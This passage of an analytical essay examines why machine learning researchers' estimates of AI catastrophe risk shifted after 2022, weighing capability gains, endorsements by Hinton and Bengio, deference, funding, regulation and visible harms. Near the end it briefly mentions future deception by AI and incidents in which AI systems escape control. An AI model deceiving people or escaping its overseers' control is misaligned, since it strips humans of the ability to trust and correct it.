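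The surveys show no sign that this argument spread widely. If it had done so by October 2023, respondents should have become more confident that machines would far surpass people soon after reaching HLMI, but their median estimates of that chance were the same in 2023 as in 2022. Medians can hide a modest shift, as they did for the value question, but this comparison is a more specific test of whether the argument changed researchers' views than the overall risk estimates are.

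Both men's accounts warrant some caution. People are not very good at knowing why they changed their minds, and a scientist would rather cite evidence than admit to following a friend. The details also vary between accounts. Time describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", which differs a little from the picture of an expert patiently looking for errors. Bengio warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

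The accounts also come from people who became famous for changing their minds. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same chatbots and was not alarmed, so the new systems did not convince every expert of that rank.

Bengio suggests that other researchers might resist accepting the danger because, as he found, it is painful to ask whether your life's work has been harmful, and people tend to look for reassuring arguments instead. This could be true of many researchers, but it is hard to test, and a sceptic could reply that it is also flattering to think of yourself as the person who saved humanity by speaking up.

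The typical ESPAI respondent seems to have brought their HLMI forecast forward, as Bengio did, without becoming more worried about what HLMI would do. Bengio became more worried after months of reflection and reading about safety, which most researchers may never have done. Severin Field's finding that researchers who know the vocabulary of AI safety are more worried fits this explanation, although the link was weak and could run in either direction.

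### Endorsements as a channel for capability

If these accounts are roughly right, the two explanations are compatible. Better models led Hinton and Bengio to expect human-level AI sooner, so they took seriously a danger they had previously put aside. They then warned the public, which may have made some of their colleagues more worried, or more willing to admit that they were. Those colleagues also used the better models themselves, so the capability gains could have influenced them directly as well as through the warnings.

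When new capabilities prompt endorsements, the total effect of capability is its direct effect plus its effect through the endorsements. Suppose that researchers' average estimate rises by 4 points, 3 because people used the new systems and 1 because of the warnings. Without the warnings, the rise would have been 3. Without the new systems, Hinton and Bengio would have stayed quiet and the rise would have been zero. Capability was therefore necessary for all 4 points and the endorsements for 1. These contributions overlap and add up to 5, so there is no single answer to what percentage each cause contributed. The 1 point is the relevant figure for judging whether warnings work, and the full 4 points for predicting how worried researchers will be after the next big model.

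However, capability gains only partly explain the endorsements. Hinton added his own argument about digital copies and chose to leave his job to make it. The organisations behind the two letters of 2023 also mattered. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter about AI research in 2015, so its concern predated ChatGPT, though it probably could not have got 30,000 people to sign its 2023 letter without ChatGPT's release.

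Researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 also mostly cited AI's capabilities when they gave reasons. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, and Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies were close to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Chan added that many prominent leaders had "thus" supported the ability to slow down, presenting their support as a result of the speed of progress. But the organisers chose which comments to display, and a signer who was mainly following her boss would be unlikely to say so.

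In September 2026, influence seems to have run both ways between eminent and lesser-known researchers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed "absurd" given the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher few outsiders had heard of, resigned from Anthropic, and senior colleagues and pioneers of the field then backed his warning. All of them were also responding to a summer of rapid progress and security incidents.

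### Whether researchers defer to eminent colleagues

Experiments on the general public suggest that people defer to experts, but only slightly. Most of these experiments test messages about scientific consensus, such as the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines in a 2022 meta-analysis in *Psychological Science*. A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by about 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12.

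Those results don't transfer easily to machine learning researchers in 2023. Researchers are experts on AI themselves, so they have less need to rely on someone else's judgement, although few of them are experts on catastrophe. There was also no consensus to report, so a researcher who wanted to defer first had to choose whom to defer to.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists many prominent people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Other eminent sceptics, such as Thomas Dietterich in Scientific American, gave no number but disputed the terms of the discussion. Researchers inclined to doubt the danger could therefore find famous colleagues who agreed with them, and the sceptics' statements would have lowered estimates, counteracting the effect of the warnings.

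A simple model shows how much deference the surveys could have detected. Suppose that a researcher who hears an endorsement moves a fraction w of the way from her own estimate to the endorser's:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × endorser's estimate

Suppose that w, the weight a researcher gives to the endorser's estimate, is 0.2, and that this estimate is 17.5%, halfway between Bengio's 20% and the middle of Hinton's range. A researcher who started at 5% would move to 7.5%, and would probably write either 5% or 10% on a survey. One who started at 50% would fall to 43.5%. The average answer to the general extinction question in 2022 was 15.7%, already close to the endorsers' own estimate, so it would rise only to about 16.1%. If researchers deferred equally to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose estimates average about 12%, the average answer would fall to about 15%.

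The flat averages in ESPAI are weaker evidence against deference than they might seem, because Hinton and Bengio, despite their public alarm, gave estimates close to the field's existing mean. A minority of very worried researchers had already pulled that mean well above the median. Deference would mostly move the highest and lowest estimates toward the mean. The effect would be easiest to see at the bottom of the scale, where someone at 0% would move to 3.5%, so comparing the number of zeros in the 2022 and 2023 answers would be a better test than comparing the averages. This model is crude, because real people don't all hear the same warning and the estimates in the list don't all refer to the same outcome or period.

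Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which AI researchers saw an endorsement and a comparison group didn't. The closest evidence is about the effect of arguments. In Field's small experiment, reading an excerpt by Russell had no clear effect on researchers, and months of paid debate changed few minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that a talk raised its audience's estimates of the risk, but few of those people worked in the field. Together with Bengio's response to Russell's book, these results suggest that arguments alone seldom change experts' views much. AI Impacts could test deference separately by showing all respondents the same short argument but attributing it to Hinton for only half of them.

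### Comparing researchers who heard an endorsement with those who didn't

Outside an experiment, the usual way to separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events at the time is to compare people who were more and less exposed to it. Suppose an eminent computer scientist gives a talk at one university in March on why AI might kill everyone. Before the talk, a survey team asked machine learning researchers there, and at a similar university she didn't visit, to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The team asks them again in April. Between the two surveys, an impressive new model comes out and everyone tries it.

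| | Average in February | Average in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with the talk | 8% | 12% | +4 points |
| University without the talk | 7% | 9% | +2 points |

Researchers at both universities used the new model, so the team takes the 2-point rise at the second university as the effect of the model and of everything else the two had in common. Subtracting it from the 4-point rise at the first leaves 2 points for the talk. Economists call this method difference in differences. The starting levels needn't be the same, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions:

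- Without the talk, estimates at the two universities would have changed by the same amount. This would fail if the first university had more language researchers, whom a new language model might alarm more.
- The speaker didn't choose the university because opinion there was already shifting.
- Nothing else happened at only one of them, such as a large grant for safety research.
- The talk did not affect researchers at the second university, for instance through a recording or a friend.
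- The same people answered both times, or at least the same kinds of people.
- The talk changed what researchers believed, and not just what they were willing to write on a form.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend for the endorsements of 2023. When Hinton left Google, practically every machine learning researcher heard the news within days, so there was no unexposed group to compare anyone with. In the university example, if news of the talk had reached the second university and had half as much effect there, the 2-point difference between the universities would be only half of the talk's effect. The full effect would be 4 points, and the new model would have contributed nothing.

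The study would also need to be large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the team would need about 630 people at each university to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. If it surveyed different people each time, it would need about 3,100 per university in each survey. No university has that many machine learning researchers, so a real study would have to group people differently, perhaps by whether they had written papers with signers of the extinction statement. But people who work with a signer such as Bengio probably also resemble him in what they study and worry about, which breaks the first assumption.

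One way to test the capability explanation is to compare company researchers with academics, since people inside AI companies see new models before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This difference could arise because seeing stronger systems makes people take such scenarios more seriously. It could also arise because people who believe in explosive growth apply for jobs at AI companies, or because employees absorb the views of their colleagues and bosses. The study can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it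 interviewed only 25 people, each at one point in time.

### What else changed at the same time

News coverage, regulation, the amount of money in AI and the harm AI was already doing all changed after 2022, along with the warnings and the models, and may also have affected how worried researchers were.

News coverage is hard to separate from both main causes, because journalists wrote about the chatbots and the warnings together. Coverage can also give an endorsement more influence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that Coxon's resignation post, once it went viral, brought the question of self-improving AI to a broader audience. Researchers wrote more about that question afterwards. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts papers on recursive self-improvement posted to the repository arXiv, and finds 18 in August 2026, 51 in September and 55 in the first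 seventeen days of October, when the daily rate was more than five times August's.

These counts track timing much more precisely than ESPAI does, but they still can't show that Coxon caused the increase. Papers usually take longer than three weeks to write, so many of the September ones were probably under way before he resigned on the 8th. The AI companies had spent the summer saying that they were close to automating their own research, which gave researchers reason enough to write about it. September is also when many researchers finish papers for ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. Researchers can also write about the subject without being worried about it.

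Funding and jobs for safety research grew over the same period. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and that July OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control superintelligent systems. Such funding lets people who were already worried work on the problem full time, and gives others a reason to describe their work as a response to catastrophic risk. Either effect could increase expressed concern on its own, though Hinton and GPT-4 are probably among the reasons for the funding. Much larger sums were going to people who build AI products, who have a reason to play down the danger. The effect of safety funding on ESPAI averages was probably small in 2023, since safety specialists would have to make up about a tenth of the sample to raise the mean by 2 points.

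Regulation came slightly too late to explain the 2023 results. The survey closed on 24 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the first international AI Safety Summit opened in Britain on 1 November. However, researchers had known for months that governments were preparing something. A summit on catastrophic risk could make the subject respectable, but it might also reassure people that someone is dealing with it. By 2026, politics and warnings were closely linked. Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of American voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development, at the same time as employees of AI companies were speaking out.

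*Visible harms* are the hardest of these to separate from capability, because more capable systems cause them. In 2023, 86% of ESPAI respondents thought that the use of AI to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. AI Impacts hadn't asked this before, so we can't know how much of that worry was new. Seeing real damage could make researchers more pessimistic about AI in general, including about extinction, or it could equally draw their attention away from extinction. Futurism describes a keynote by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", and another observer's complaint that Bengio had discussed future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos already in circulation. A researcher who agreed with them might become more worried about AI overall but give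 a lower probability of extinction.

Incidents in which AI systems escape control are different because they resemble the catastrophe itself on a small scale. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, closed before recent incidents of this kind, and its lead author said she was sure they would have influenced the results if they had happened earlier. She may well be right, and such incidents could also affect machine learning researchers' views, but checking would require asking the same people the same questions again.
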